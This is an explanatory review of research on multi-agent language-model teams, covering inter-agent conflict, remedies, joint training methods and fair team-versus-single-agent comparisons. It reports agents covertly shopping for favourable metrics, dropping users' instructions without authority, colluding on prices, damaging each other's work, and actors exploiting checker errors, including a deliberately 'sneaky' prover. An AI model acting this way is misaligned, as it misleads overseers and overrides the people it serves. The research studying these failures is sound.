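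All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which may have helped them guess one another's intentions. But similarity can also hurt. In another Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do it. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

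Agents can also damage a shared resource without hostility. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

### Does a truce serve the users?

The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the instructions had to fail. An endless fight is the worst result, because nobody gets a working program. If the agents agree to stop, leave the program intact and ask a human, the work takes longer, but the human can still choose any of the languages.

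In several episodes, the truce between Mythos 5 agents included a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result. The agent working in Rust had expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript then handed over the program and stopped following their users' instructions.

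The speed contest may not have been a fair way to settle the conflict, because speed may not have been the reason for either instruction. A user might have chosen Go because the company's engineers know it, and the contest result would then be irrelevant to that choice. The agents also had no authority to agree to drop their instructions. It would have been better to stop fighting, keep all three versions and tell each user about the conflict before any agent conceded.

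Agreement between agents can also harm people whom no agent represents. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, the sellers still matched prices to the penny through the public listings. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion, a separate failure in which agents cooperate when people want them to compete. A high truce rate is therefore a good sign only if the terms are acceptable to the people affected.

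### Four remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Helps most when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One objective with a priority order | One person controls the whole team | Agents may follow the first priority too strictly |
| Separate permissions | An agent could damage others' work | Blocks some useful changes |
| Neutral arbiter | The dispute is about evidence | Extra work, and the arbiter may copy one side |
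| Referral to a human | Users' instructions clash | Delay and the person's time |

Agents can use a priority order to choose between duties, but they may apply it badly. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave two small models 96 invented policy choices. The models had to rule out any policy that broke a limit protecting one person, then choose the remaining policy that was best for everybody. Qwen3 8B chose the right policy 8 times and Mistral Small 4 times. Most of their other choices respected the limit but gave the protected person the best possible result while leaving everyone else worse off. An instruction such as "accuracy first, then speed" could similarly lead a checker to ignore speed.

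Telling agents their duties also has side effects. When Xie and colleagues told the models to judge the arguments independently, the models sided with the vague majority 28 percent of the time, down from 48 percent. But they also followed a well-argued majority that agreed with the conference less often, 91 percent of the time instead of 99. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from a general reluctance to follow majorities.

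Permissions do not depend on an agent's judgement. In the migration experiment, agents could lock one another out because they had administrator rights. Without those rights, each could still have built its own version, and a person could have chosen one. Separate permissions limit the damage from a conflict but don't determine which agent's goal should take priority.

Ali compared a broad and a narrow rule for when a reviewer could overrule a proposal. Under the broad rule, any readable recommendation from the reviewer took effect. Under the narrow rule, called the "evidence gate", a program let the reviewer replace a proposal only after confirming that the proposal broke the protective limit and the replacement did not. With each model, the reviewer replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones under the broad rule, and none under the evidence gate. The gate rules out such replacements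 because a correct proposal never breaks the limit.

The gate also blocks improvements to proposals that obey the limit but could be better. This did little harm on the policy choices, where the reviewers seldom found the best option. They found it much more often on a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects. There, when proposals were acceptable but not the best, the gate lowered the share of tasks that ended with the best choice by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral. A narrow permission is therefore a good choice when the reviewer often spoils correct work, but not when most proposals are merely acceptable and the reviewer can improve them.

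A neutral arbiter suits disputes in which each side can present evidence. *VeriEvol* (2026) describes a system for creating maths questions in which a separate agent weighs the solver's answer against a verifier's objections. This agent changes the answer if good evidence supports the objection, keeps it if the objection is weak, and discards the question if neither side is reliable. Discarding a question matters little when a system is making thousands of them, but it is not an option for tasks that must produce a result, such as scheduling a conference.

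The arbiter also has to examine the evidence for itself. Yao and colleagues found that the more a judge echoed the debaters, the more often it chose wrong answers, and that prompts telling a judge to be more or less agreeable made little difference. Even a perfect arbiter could report which language is fastest, but somebody would still have to give it the authority to decide whose instruction takes priority.

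Referral to a human can settle questions of authority, and it can also be worth its cost when the evidence is unclear. In the earlier example, suppose a person always judges correctly but each referral costs 0.3. Referring a result is then worth, on average:

p − 0.1(1 − p) − 0.3 = 1.1p − 0.4

Referring a result beats rejecting it when p, the chance that it is correct, is above 27 percent, and beats accepting it when p is below 92 percent. Of the 100 results, the team would refer the thirty with a 60 percent chance of being correct, raising its score from 41 to about 52. Referring those thirty is no longer worthwhile if each referral takes more than 0.66 off the score.

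Agents may not ask for help when they should. Ali gave the reviewers an explicit option to escalate whenever they couldn't verify a comparison, and neither model used it in 288 reviews. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals in that test, so it had good reason to ask. The Claude agents that reached a truce often asked for a human, but in many cases only after they had damaged one another's work. A safer design has ordinary software pause the agents and notify both users as soon as two agents try to make incompatible changes to the same program.

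## Can agents be trained for complementary roles?

Most of the teams described so far consist of ordinary models with role prompts. A prompt can tell a model to look for mistakes, but it may not make the model any better at finding them. Training can, by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and software adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

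Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MarsRL*, compared prompted and trained versions of a three-agent team. A Solver answers a maths problem, a Verifier reports errors and a Corrector repairs them. An earlier team of this kind, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the same model solved none in a single round. With most open models, however, adding a Verifier and a Corrector made results slightly worse. The table gives accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition:

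| Model | Solver alone | Whole team |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, prompted | 86.2% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompted | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, after joint training | 91.1% | 93.3% |

Joint training raised the Qwen3 30B team's accuracy by 7.7 points. The Solver's improvement accounts for 4.6 of these, and the rest came from better checking and correcting, which lowered accuracy by 0.9 points before training and raised it by 2.2 afterwards. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained Verifier and Corrector helped other Solvers, so they had learned more than how to work with one particular Solver.

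### MALT: each role learns from its own data

An early method for training such a team was MALT, which Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *MALT*, tested on three copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. A generator answers the question, a verifier criticises the answer, and a refiner uses both to write the final answer. Training has five steps:

1. For each training question, the generator writes three answers. The verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final answers from each critique. This produces a tree with 27 final answers.
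2. Software compares the final answers with the answer key and gives each a value of 1 or 0.
3. The value of a critique is the average value of the three final answers that followed it. The value of a generator's answer is the average value of its three critiques.
4. Any output with a value above 0.5 counts as good, and the rest count as bad.
5. Each copy of the model trains on the outputs from its own role. All three learn to imitate good outputs. The verifier and refiner then also learn from pairs of good and bad outputs written for the same input.

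Suppose the refiner makes three attempts after each critique and gets three right answers after the first critique, two after the second and none after the third. The critiques have values of 1, 0.67 and 0, so the verifier learns to prefer the first two to the third. The generator's answer has the average of these values, 0.56, and counts as good even if it is wrong, because its value depends on how often the other agents end up with the right answer. The generator therefore learns to write answers that the other agents can use.

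Motwani and colleagues report relative improvements of 7 to 16 percent over a single untrained model. But MALT also runs the team three times and takes a vote on the answer, so the untrained team with the same voting is a fairer comparison:

| Arrangement | MATH (competition maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | CSQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.5% | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| Untrained team | 51.8% | 84.8% | 77.5% |
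| Trained team | 52.3% | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Untrained team with voting | 53.5% | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| Trained team with voting | 57.3% | 90.5% | 81.5% |

Training added 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points with voting but almost nothing without it, apparently because the trained models occasionally produced nonsense that a vote could filter out. The gains were also about as large as the variation in scores between test samples. Still, replacing any one of the trained agents with an untrained copy lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points on every benchmark, which suggests all three had learned something useful.

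### Which message made the difference?

MALT collects its data once, from untrained agents. Many later methods keep training on new runs, so that each agent can adapt as its partners change. The simplest approach is to reward every agent for the team's final result, but this can reinforce mistakes. If the Solver gives a right answer, the Verifier wrongly reports an error, and the Corrector returns the right answer anyway, the Verifier is still rewarded. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the Solver and Corrector for right answers, and the Verifier for correctly judging whether the answer it received was right.

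Separate rewards are harder to design when one agent's success depends on the other's skill. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher that finds documents and a generator that answers from them. The generator can also decline to answer. The rewards depend on whether the documents contain the answer:

| Documents | Generator's response | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
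|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Declines | 0 | 1 |
| Insufficient | Any answer | 0 | 0 |

The searcher loses no reward when the generator misreads good documents. But it earns a reward only if the generator uses them, so it learns to find evidence that suits the generator's current ability.

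Under this scheme, the generator may learn to decline too often, because declining is easier than working out a right answer. The researchers counter this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones during training, so that the generator has to practise answering from messy evidence.

On seven sets of questions, the trained pair averaged 42.3 percent with one model and 47.2 percent with another. A single agent trained to search and answer scored 39.6 and 45.6 percent. With both models, two of the three earlier methods for training teams did worse than this single agent. So dividing the work and training the agents is not enough if the rewards are badly designed.

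A more general way to assign credit is to replay one decision while keeping everything before it fixed. Failure attribution is a similar problem for a single failed run, but training requires assigning credit to thousands of messages, in both successful and failed runs.

In the conference example, suppose the failure analyst could send the actor one of three lessons. Software restores the team to the moment before the lesson, inserts each one in turn and lets the actor finish the timetable four times. A lesson's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other two:

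| Lesson | Accepted timetables | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Place talks 2, 5, 9 and 11 first" | 3 of 4 | 0.75 − 0.375 = +0.375 |
| "Keep talk 1 out of the hall" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| "Keep talk 11 out of room B" | 1 of 4 | 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375 |

A method that scored only whole runs would give the third lesson full credit whenever the actor happened to succeed after reading it.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, developed this idea into a training method called C3. They first tested its accuracy on a team of two, in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. With four replays per message, C3's ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 new replays. Two separate 16-replay rankings correlated at only 0.73, so C3 was close to the practical limit. A model trained on the same data to predict the value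 of each message reached 0.29.

The researchers then trained the two-agent team with C3 and two other methods. On a set of 500 maths problems, with answers limited to 512 tokens, C3 reached 82.8 percent. A method that gave every message the whole run's score reached 74.5 percent, and one that predicted values reached 69.3 percent. On easier school maths, C3 and the whole-run method tied at 93.4 percent. C3's advantage was also smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens, where C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average and the prediction method by 1.2. Part of the large gain at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to work within a tight limit.

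Chen and colleagues call their credit "exact", apart from random variation between replays, but this holds only if the software can restore everything that affects the outcome. If another customer books the main hall between replays, later lessons are tested on a harder task. There is also little to measure when a message barely affects the result. When the researchers split the replays of a team's opening message into two halves and compared the rankings, the correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The random error per message did not depend directly on the number of agents. The correlation was low in the ten-agent chain because the alternatives for the opening message were almost equally good.

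### Training an actor against a checker

Most work has no answer key, unlike school maths, so developers may want to reward an actor for satisfying a checker. This can go badly wrong because the actor may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

The checker described earlier approves 90 percent of right answers and has a false acceptance rate of 20 percent, so it approves 41 percent of answers from an actor that is right 30 percent of the time. If the actor discovers a style of wrong answer that the checker approves 60 percent of the time, training will favour that style. Once the actor uses it for every answer, the approval rate rises to 60 percent while accuracy falls to zero. The false acceptance rate on the actor's answers has then tripled, even though the checker has not changed.

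Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed this effect at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. In one experiment on school maths problems, they rewarded a prover model only for how convincing its solutions were to a smaller verifier model. They continued each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent.

The researchers' main method uses such deception to improve the verifier. They instruct the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, they reward it for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for incorrect ones that do. At the start of each round, they use the answer key to train a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from all earlier provers. Then they train the prover against it.

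Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and its errors became subtler. Robustness also depended on the verifier's size. The main experiments used a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier ten times larger resisted every attack the researchers tried after the first round, but one as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the verifier's mistakes more easily when the two models are similar, although poor training settings could also explain the result.

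The game also kept solutions from becoming harder for people to check. When the researchers trained a prover only to get right answers, its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes. The helpful prover's solutions stayed about as easy to check as they were before training. Its accuracy improved, though less than that of the prover trained only for right answers, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes another way to keep a strong model understandable to a weaker one. The two models write parts of the same solution during training, but only the stronger one learns, so it has to write in a way its partner can continue.

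### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the checker's criticisms

The prover-verifier game needs an answer key to train the verifier, but a written proof has no single answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead had mathematicians score proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for serious flaws. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is:

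1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier can earn this reward in full while reporting faults that don't exist. For example, if a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false, the verifier can give it 0 but report an error in the fifth step, which is correct. An actor that followed this criticism would repair the wrong step. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

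The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that gave these ratings also supplied part of the training reward, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated.

The researchers next trained a proof-writing model with the verifier's score as its reward. When it also had to assess its own proofs, it tended to approve its mistakes, like the self-checking models described earlier. To discourage this, they divided the reward:

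0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains its flaws receives a reward of 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, it receives nothing. A complete proof with an accurate assessment receives 1, so the model still has a strong incentive to write a correct proof.

As the actor improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. The researchers automated most of the work of scoring these examples. For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checks the faults they report. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof receives a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last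 two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and the researchers found that its scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

This could still fail if the verifier and meta-verifier missed the same kinds of flaws, because a proof would get a perfect score if no analysis mentioned its flaws. The best evidence against a serious problem comes from experts who graded the finished proofs. They found that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

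The researchers started each round of proof-writing training from the latest verifier, and later combined the two skills so that a single model both wrote and checked the proofs. Separate training goals were useful, but the finished system did not need separate models.

Training with a more accurate checker does not always produce a better actor. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on tasks that are only partly checkable, such as answering health questions. Checkers that agreed more closely with leading models did not consistently produce better results. Low-cost checkers cut the estimated cost of grading by about 99 percent, and the resulting models scored an average of 1 to 3 points below the best, although some individual losses were larger. A cheap checker may therefore be good enough for an actor that has not learned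 to exploit it, but the prover-verifier results suggest watching for an approval rate that rises without a matching rise in accuracy.

### When one agent stops contributing

Joint training can also leave one agent doing almost nothing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this "lazy agent" problem in earlier systems. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other may avoid trying anything new because its experiments could spoil the first agent's results.

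Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found the same problem in ReMA, a language-model team in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. They measured each message's influence by hiding it from the model and seeing how much the next message changed. As training went on, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. It often sent blank messages or copied the planner, so the planner did nearly all the work.

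The trained team also performed poorly. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks, including results for a repaired version that the researchers call Dr. MAMR:

| Arrangement | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted team, no training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| ReMA team | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| One trained agent | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Dr. MAMR team | 58.4% | 62.5% |

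Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula that divides the learning signal from each run by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation both succeed, each turn in the shorter one gets three times the weight. Blank and copied messages tend to occur in shorter conversations, so training reinforces them. They say the formula also favours short conversations when runs fail, but the same arithmetic would penalise short failed conversations more heavily. Their explanation therefore seems to work only for successful runs.

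Dr. MAMR removes the division, rewards messages that influence the next step, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if discarding the earlier work makes the model more confident in a correct final answer or less confident in a wrong one. On a set of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3 percent. The score fell to 47.9 percent with the division restored, 45.3 percent without the influence reward and 50.6 percent without restarts.

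Rewarding influence can also reward confusing messages, since they can change the next step as much as helpful ones. Dr. MAMR limits this risk by also rewarding the final result. C3's replays avoid the problem more directly because they measure whether a message makes success more likely. Simply telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised ReMA's score on one benchmark from 74.4 to 75.6 percent but did not restore the reasoning agent's influence.

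### Will developers train agents as teams?

In Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain predict that developers will train agents to collaborate. They argue that developers will want more parallel agents because these save time and can use more tokens than fit in one context window. The agents will have to share information and avoid damaging one another's work. Developers currently manage this with detailed prompts, which Ho and Denain expect to fade away as training improves, as the instruction to "think step by step" did. A trained lead agent could decide how many agents a task needs and how to divide the work.

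Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 other agents, and the model's successor, K2.6, could direct 300. Kimi K2.5 was the clearest public example in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), which surveyed research and products up to May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools that run several agents, but by then neither company had disclosed whether it trained the models to coordinate. Zhang found no published method for training a lead agent to decide when to stop, although a team that continues too long can waste a lot of computation.

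Epoch AI acknowledges two objections to the prediction. Customers may prefer a cheaper single agent for low-value tasks, and teams help much less when the parts of a task need a lot of shared context. Epoch AI expects most economically important work to divide well enough, but acknowledges that the share is unknown. Training a team also takes a lot of compute. In MarsRL, one run through five agents could reach 320,000 tokens, so the researchers had to start training on each agent's output before the whole run had finished.

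Training a model to use many agents also doesn't guarantee that it will use them well. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of lead agents, Kimi K2.5 kept the most agents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the lead agent avoided unnecessary waiting and repeated work. Anthropic has not disclosed whether or how it trained Claude to coordinate agents, so this is not a clean comparison of trained and untrained lead agents.

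Finally, most of the experiments above train fixed roles, while Epoch AI expects agents to choose their own division of labour. For example, MALT's verifier learns to criticise answers, but not to decide whether a question needs a verifier. The gains from training fixed roles are so far only indirect evidence for Epoch AI's prediction. DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests that developers could instead train one model to do several jobs and start extra copies only when a task needs them.

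## When does a divided team beat one agent with the same resources?

Many tests compare a team with a single attempt by one agent. If the team wins, the reason may be its division of labour or the extra attempts, tokens and feedback it received.

Suppose one agent produces a valid conference timetable 40 percent of the time, and the venue's booking system can check timetables without using the agents' resources. Three agents working independently will produce at least one valid timetable 78 percent of the time (1 − 0.6³). A team of three that shares its work and succeeds 70 percent of the time therefore does worse than three separate attempts, even though it does much better than a single agent.

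This happens in published research too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies that compare teams with single agents. One of them, by Choi and colleagues, tested debates between five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Five separate answers and a vote | 74.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

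The debate is more than four points more accurate than a single answer. But a vote on the debaters' five first answers, given before they had read one another's, is about three points more accurate than the debate, so debating used extra tokens and lowered accuracy.

Five of the nine studies reported results for a single agent answering once and for a single agent answering several times independently. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single agent could also answer several times. Only about 15 of those 53 leads had been large enough to rule out chance. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so these figures don't show how often teams help in general.

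### What a fair test has to match

Even a vote among five answers uses far fewer tokens than a debate among five agents, because debaters also read one another's messages. Suppose n agents talk for T rounds, and in every round after the first, each reads the latest message from each of the others. Let r be the share of an ordinary call's tokens that the model writes, with the prompt making up the rest. The debate then costs as much as this many independent answers:

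nT + (T − 1)n(n − 1)r

With five agents, three rounds and prompts as long as the answers (r = 0.5), the debate uses the same resources as 35 independent answers, 15 for the calls and 20 for the reading.

Besides tokens, the resources that can differ include thinking tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and calls to tools or evaluators, all of which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists. A test can match one of these and leave another very unequal. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) describes a team in which each agent can submit a result only once every 120 seconds. One agent queued the next steps and assigned each to a named teammate. This was good coordination, but five agents can also submit five times as often as one. A fair test would let the single agent submit as often as the whole team.

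Tests can rarely match every resource at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes crediting a team with a gain only if the single agent had at least as much of each resource the test sets out to match. A gain can be ruled out if the single agent did as well with the same amount or less.

Voting also works only when answers can be compared directly. If the task is to write a report, a better baseline for the team is a single agent that reads several independent drafts and writes the final version, using as many tokens as the team.

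### Equal budgets on reasoning questions

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The study used four models and gave the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent could use all of them on one line of reasoning, while the teams had to divide them. In one team, for example, two agents tried to solve the problem, a third extracted facts and a fourth looked for pitfalls.

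With 100 thinking tokens, the debating team averaged 37.0 percent and the single agent 29.0 percent, but Tran and Kiela found that 100 tokens were too few for either to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39.0 percent and the debating team 38.0 percent.

The paper's title overstates this result. According to the *PACE* audit, the single agent's average lead across 96 comparisons was only 0.7 percentage points, and the teams were ahead in 32 of them. But the teams had extra prompts and messages, which the budget did not count, so a tie is still a poor result for them.

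Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team's agents write after reading C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) measures how much the original text, C, reveals about the answer, Y. The messages are made from C, so they can't reveal more about Y than C does, and a summary may reveal less. A perfect reader would therefore never do better with the messages than with the original text.

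However, language models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or be distracted by irrelevant text. A team that filters the document first may then do better, even though its messages contain less information than the original. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent has trouble using its context.

A team can also have an advantage if its agents start with different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden profile like the ones Anthropic used, in which the facts every agent knows favour a wrong choice. Five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to choose among four candidates.

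| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 30 separate answers, each from partial facts | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate, with the facts split among five agents | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting while using almost the same resources, but it still did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25 percent of the time. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with text from unrelated questions, accuracy rose to 24.8 percent, so the agents probably weren't learning much from one another. Giving one agent all the facts helped much more, as it did in Anthropic's test.

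Agents running the same model also debated ordinary multiple-choice questions, and all of them saw the same text. Debate scored 56.7 percent, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1 percent and used about 30 percent fewer tokens. The difference in scores could be due to chance. But all five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent for five separate answers.

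These tests used fairly simple team designs, and a better-designed team might do better. To test this, Dylan and colleagues (2026) compared an evolved team of a planner, an executor and a critic with an evolved single agent. According to Yang and colleagues, the team was no better when both had the same total number of model calls. The Argonne experiments had more mixed results. In one, teams beat a single agent with retries but used 8 to 13 times as many tokens. In the other, the two roughly tied.

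### Five designs on six kinds of work

Questions with a short answer may be a poor test of teams, because there is little work to divide. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested longer tasks in which agents use tools and react to the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
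- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent assigns the work, but the agents can also exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using the same tools and prompts throughout. The table gives average success rates for three of the designs:

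| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on web searches (35 percent) and office tasks (66 percent). No team beat the single agent at fixing bugs or crafting. Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was almost zero because large gains and losses cancelled out.

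Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent examined these one at a time and did not get far with any of them.

Crafting in the game has a fixed order. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its budget on messages about a task that needed only three steps.

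Much of the gain in financial analysis came without coordination. Independent agents, which never communicated, gained about 20 points, compared with 28 for the centralised team. Communication and checking by a lead agent added the other eight.

The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues say they matched them at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per run, but they also report that centralised teams had nearly the same overall success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total. The losses on crafting are still convincing, since extra tokens did not prevent them. The gains on financial analysis are less certain because a single agent with three times the tokens might also have improved.

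The two coding benchmarks are also weaker evidence because each used only 20 tasks. A single model's score could easily be off by 20 points, although averaging over eight models makes the overall pattern more reliable.

### How errors spread in each design

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts the failures of teams into 14 types in three groups: badly specified work, agents that misunderstand or ignore one another, and inadequate checking. A single agent can also suffer from the first and third, but the second occurs only in teams.

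Kim and colleagues built on this classification to measure the errors in each design:

| Design | Turns per task | Error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 1.0 | – |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

The error amplification value of 17.2 for independent agents estimates, from the records of the runs, how much extra work resulted from failures between agents. It doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers, since the teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Error amplification also did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences between designs.

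Still, the order of the designs makes sense. When agents work independently, no other agent checks their work before the software joins their outputs. A lead agent or another agent can catch some mistakes earlier. Designs with such checking made 23 percent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 5 percent more.

The lead agent was especially good at keeping track of facts. Single agents failed to use something already established in 16 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 8 percent for centralised teams and 24 percent for independent agents. Hybrid teams also had a lead agent, but their more complicated communication led their agents to misread messages, claim the same work or disagree about the state of the task much more often than agents in other teams.

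All this checking takes time away from the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with team size n as follows:

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, from about 24 to 69. As the team grows on a fixed budget, each agent soon has little left for its own work, and the researchers put the practical limit at three or four agents. That limit applies to their small budgets and may not hold for projects that run for days.

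### Do better models need teams less?

Early studies reported large gains from teams. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, repeated three of them with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Task | ChatGPT, one agent | ChatGPT, team | Gemini, one agent | Gemini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
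| School maths (GSM8K) | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

The teams' gains fell from 8–21 points to 1–3 points. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since a team can't add 20 points to a score of 90. But the teams also fixed a smaller share of the single agent's failures. That share fell from 63 to 31 percent on HumanEval and from 33 to 6 percent on MBPP.

A simple model from *PACE* helps explain why discussion helps strong agents less. Let p be the chance that an agent is right before a round of discussion. The discussion turns a wrong agent right with probability g, and a right agent wrong with probability h. Average accuracy then changes by:

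(1 − p)g − ph

This is positive only when p is below g / (g + h). If g is 0.3 and h is 0.1, discussion helps agents that are right less than 75 percent of the time. It raises accuracy by six points when p is 60 percent but lowers it by six when p is 90 percent, because few agents are left to correct and many can be misled. A checker that blocks bad changes reduces h, so even strong agents can benefit from discussion. A stronger model may also be harder to mislead, which would reduce h too.

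Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents usually stops helping once a single agent can solve about 45 percent of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted 94 percent of the cases in their two coding benchmarks.

The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. The finding that teams do well on the same tasks as single agents passed the strictest tests, but the finding that extra agents help less on those tasks narrowly failed the correction for testing many factors at once. The paper's data also contain clear exceptions to the rule. Decentralised teams helped with office tasks even though one agent already solved 63 percent of them, and centralised teams did worse than one agent on command-line tasks even though one agent solved only 34 percent.

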